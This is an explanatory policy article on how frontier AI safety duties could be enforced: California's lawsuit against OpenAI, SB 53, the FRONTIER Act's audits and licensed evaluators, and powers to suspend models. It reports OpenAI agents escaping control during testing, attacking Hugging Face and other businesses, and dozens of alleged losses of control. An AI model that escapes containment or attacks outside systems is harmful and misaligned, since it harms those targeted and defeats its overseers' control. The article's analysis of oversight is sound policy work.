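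The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and money to deal with the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. Persuading a judge to halt frontier AI development at five companies would be much harder.

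### What older laws can do that SB 53 can't

| | SB 53's penalty clause | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Public prosecutors, and people with a special injury of their own |
| Which companies | Large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation in government suits; restitution | Mainly the cost of removing the nuisance |
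| Court orders | None mentioned | Injunction | Abatement |

The older laws have no compute or revenue threshold. SB 53 imposes no duties on the invented company Larkfield, because its model falls below the law's compute threshold. The Attorney General could still sue Larkfield under the older laws if its agents attacked businesses in California or if it misled customers there about its safeguards. He could also act on harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

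A lawsuit also gives the state better ways to get information. Having sued, California can demand internal emails and test records through discovery, question employees under oath and ask the judge to penalise OpenAI for withholding information. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no comparable powers of his own and sets no fine for ignoring his questions. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider that withholds information.

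A violation of a specific law can also support a claim under a general one. One of Florida's counts treats alleged violations of a federal children's privacy law as an unfair practice in themselves. California could probably do the same with SB 53, because its Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices. The Attorney General could then seek an injunction as well as a penalty. Private plaintiffs might also try this, though a company would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General.

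The outcome is quite uncertain, especially for the public nuisance claim. California courts accepted such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous, which may be why the complaint repeatedly states that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company didn't control the drugs after selling them. This objection is weaker against OpenAI, which was running the agents itself, but a judge might still decide that a risk to everyone with an internet connection is too broad to be a nuisance.

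A law against "unfair" practices also leaves careful companies uncertain, because they may learn what containment was adequate only when a judge rules that theirs wasn't. With SB 53, by contrast, they can read in advance what they have to publish and when. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Meta could continue as before until somebody sued them.

The lead paint case began in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. California's case against OpenAI could move much faster, but even a two-year case would span several generations of models. In a comment on Vinyas's summary, Garrett Baker predicts that the suit will move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the trial. The state would have to persuade a judge to grant one before discovery had produced much evidence.

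A court can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone, but the Attorney General has to know about the danger first, and neither the Unfair Competition Law nor the law of nuisance requires a company to tell him. The public learned of OpenAI's agents because Hugging Face noticed that they had attacked it. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, Bonta might never have had a reason to ask about the other incidents.

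## What would make the duties easier to enforce?

Most proposals for better enforcement would give officials a more reliable source of information than victims who go public, or more power to act on what they learn. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

### What a compliance audit can check

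Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its own safety framework. In a compliance audit, an independent auditor compares what the company promised with what it did. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to commission an audit every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. To count as large, a company must pass California's compute threshold and, over three years, have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include some companies with too little revenue for SB 53's heavier duties to apply.

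The value of an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Suppose Larkfield were large enough to need an audit and had promised not to release any model whose safeguards fail in more than 5% of attacks.

| Access | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the system card gives a failure rate below 5% |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the testers really recorded 4 successes in 200 attempts, and whether managers saw the figure before the release |
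| The model and its safeguards | Whether a repeat of the attacks gives a similar result |

The bill gives auditors access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Roll Call quoted a critic of an earlier draft who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets. The July text lets companies require auditors to work on their premises and restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend an unwelcome finding.

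Auditors also distinguish between levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for inconsistencies, then report that they found no sign of a problem. For reasonable assurance, they test the records themselves and state that the company complied. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors assess whether a company has "substantially complied", but the Act doesn't specify a level of assurance, so two auditors could reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, has proposed a scale of four assurance levels for AI companies. The highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

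AI companies have had little outside review so far. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all the reasoning, which suggests that such a review needn't be a formality. But the review covered only one report, which Anthropic had chosen to submit, and did not assess the company's compliance with its whole framework. More evidence may follow, as *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by an author from Fathom, which promotes independent verification, mentions state bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut.

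### Who pays the auditor?

Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, who therefore have a reason to please them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the following year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, required the lead auditor to rotate after five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. These reforms alone didn't make audits reliable. In about 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably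 lower.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. Measuring factory emissions is also easier than judging an AI safeguard.

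The FRONTIER Act only partly protects auditors' independence. It bars an auditor and the company it audits from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the company still picks its auditor and can switch the next year, so a lenient firm is more likely to keep the work. A government office could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, as in Gujarat. That seems a cheap improvement because the industry has so few companies to audit.

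### Licensed evaluators

A compliance audit wouldn't catch a company that faithfully follows a lax framework. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, in which a licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

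To get a licence, an evaluator must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing methods are good enough. It then reports on the developer at least every six months, including on models the developer uses only internally. The developer and the government receive each report at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a more favourable version before the government sees it.

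Suppose a report arrives on 1 March 2028. The developer has until 15 March to tell the evaluator how it will respond to the recommendations. If it does so on 15 March, the evaluator has until 22 March to judge whether the response is adequate. By 31 March, the developer must send the government the main findings and that judgement.

The bill sets no direct penalty for a developer that rejects the recommendations. Officials could write rules that make some corrections compulsory, but they don't have to. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an evaluator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. This is still a value judgement, but the company that profits from the release no longer makes it alone.

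King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours licensing because it lets methods change without a new law. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would have evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price.

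Licensing would reduce that competition without ending it, because developers could still shop around among licensed evaluators. The FRONTIER Act addresses this mainly by revoking an evaluator's licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill also protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Immunity may attract evaluators to a new and risky market, but it removes one of the pressures that make financial auditors careful.

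Critics often argue that licensing favours large firms, which can more easily afford the paperwork. This objection is weak for developers, because the duty to hire a licensed evaluator applies only to companies that spend billions, but it is stronger for evaluators, because a small group of specialists might never get a licence. The bill lets licensed evaluators subcontract work to such groups and requires a yearly report to Congress on competition and independence in the market.

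Officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them, and states couldn't cover them with similar laws of their own. An earlier text by Senator Mark Warner, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), avoids fixed thresholds by covering any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. A company would find that test harder to apply before training a model.

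### Three proposals in Congress

Senators Schatz and Warner want the government to do more of the checking itself. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that their bill would establish an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) adds that the board could set enforceable standards.

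| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Schatz-Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed private evaluators, for very large developers | Private evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | A federal board |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Not reported |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported | $250,000 per violation per day |
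| Effect on state law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Not reported |
| Status | In committee | Under revision; not introduced | Introduced on 24 September; no committee vote scheduled by early October |

None of these is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Grube reports that Schatz, Warner and a colleague tried to force a Senate vote on their bill. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

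*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block models and override state laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Daily penalties would make the FRONTIER Act a stronger deterrent than SB 53. A company that gained $40 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests would risk $14 million if a court counted only those 14 days, and more than $40 million if the violation lasted six weeks. Courts could also order the company to comply, and state attorneys general could bring cases under the federal law.

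In return, California, New York and Illinois would lose their frontier AI laws, according to Hashim. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date, whereas a broader draft in June would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some of the state rules the Act would replace are stronger. For example, SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, while the federal ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the company knows are false. The bill would not override general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

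### The power to stop a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to take a dangerous model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for harm is the same as SB 53's. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

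The Secretary could act before completing the formal finding. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days of asking. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the danger continued. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic's draft uses similar harm thresholds but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge to block a model, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

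Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the wording on state law, which was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said the draft leaves out some of what the company wants, partly because newer ideas aren't ready to become legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that even as a starting point for negotiations, the draft suggests Anthropic would accept too little. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

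There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a blocking power could delay useful models and an official could abuse it to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim attributes Anthropic's caution to its treatment by a "capricious executive branch". A mistaken order would also be expensive. If a two-week delay costs Larkfield $40 million, a 45-day suspension would cost about $129 million at the same rate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds.

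But waiting for a judge could be far worse if the danger is real, because nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack. The two proposals could be combined in an order that takes effect immediately and is reviewed by a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act already limits the delay to useful releases in other ways. It requires no approval before launch, and the Secretary can restrict one feature or group of users instead of the whole model. If the government tested every model before release, as some senators want, it would need a firm deadline for each review to avoid a queue.

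The emergency power might not have stopped OpenAI's tests in July, because the Secretary would have had to show that the escaped agents could soon cause a catastrophe.

### Reports on models still in testing

SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report those agents because they hurt nobody. Constantin reports that OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law when it proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

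OpenAI published its request on 21 August 2026, ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing bills, which left almost no time to debate it. A new session opens on 7 December, but a change passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, its override would probably block the amendment.

The federal bill would close much of the same gap. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of its parameters, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, this duty wouldn't depend on whether the model accessed confidential information. A company might still argue that a model in testing falls outside the bill, whose definition covers only models that a company offers or "uses" in commerce.

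The wording could also produce too many reports, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". If many of OpenAI's 80 or more alleged losses of control were trivial, for example, officials could spend their time on similar reports and miss a serious one. They could ask for a short notice of every escape and a full report only when an agent reaches an outside system. Leaving out harmless escapes altogether would be a mistake, since they may be the only warning before a harmful one.

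### Staff, pay and access

Private evaluators would do much of the technical work under the FRONTIER Act, but somebody in government has to judge the evaluators, because an audit easily becomes a formality if nobody competent reads it. With New York City's bias audits, for example, city officials missed most of the potential problems that the state comptroller's staff found.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and evaluators. It would then have to license evaluators, review every incident report from a developer and be ready to defend an emergency order within weeks. The bill doesn't specify how many staff would do this work. An earlier bill sponsored by Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues would have created an office with 50 technical experts, according to the advocacy group CAIP. That is more than the 38 people on the EU AI Office's safety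 team, but still few if several companies release models in the same month.

Hiring experts would be difficult on ordinary government pay. Most federal salaries can't exceed about $200,000 a year, and an experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that, including shares. A special pay scale would help. If 50 experts cost $500,000 each a year, including overheads, the total would be $25 million. Split among ten very large developers, that would be $2.5 million each, less than 0.1% of the minimum that such a company spends on AI development. But the fees in the FRONTIER Act pay only for running the register of developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest.

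Government experts also need access to evaluators' reports and to the models themselves. The bill lets officials read evaluators' unredacted reports and supporting material, and order a new assessment when they doubt an old one, but it gives them no express power to test a model. The European Commission has that power but too few staff to use it often. A regulator with the power and enough staff could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat had some of the pollution measurements repeated. Qiao and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between countries, so that officials can track over time whether companies carry out their safety commitments.
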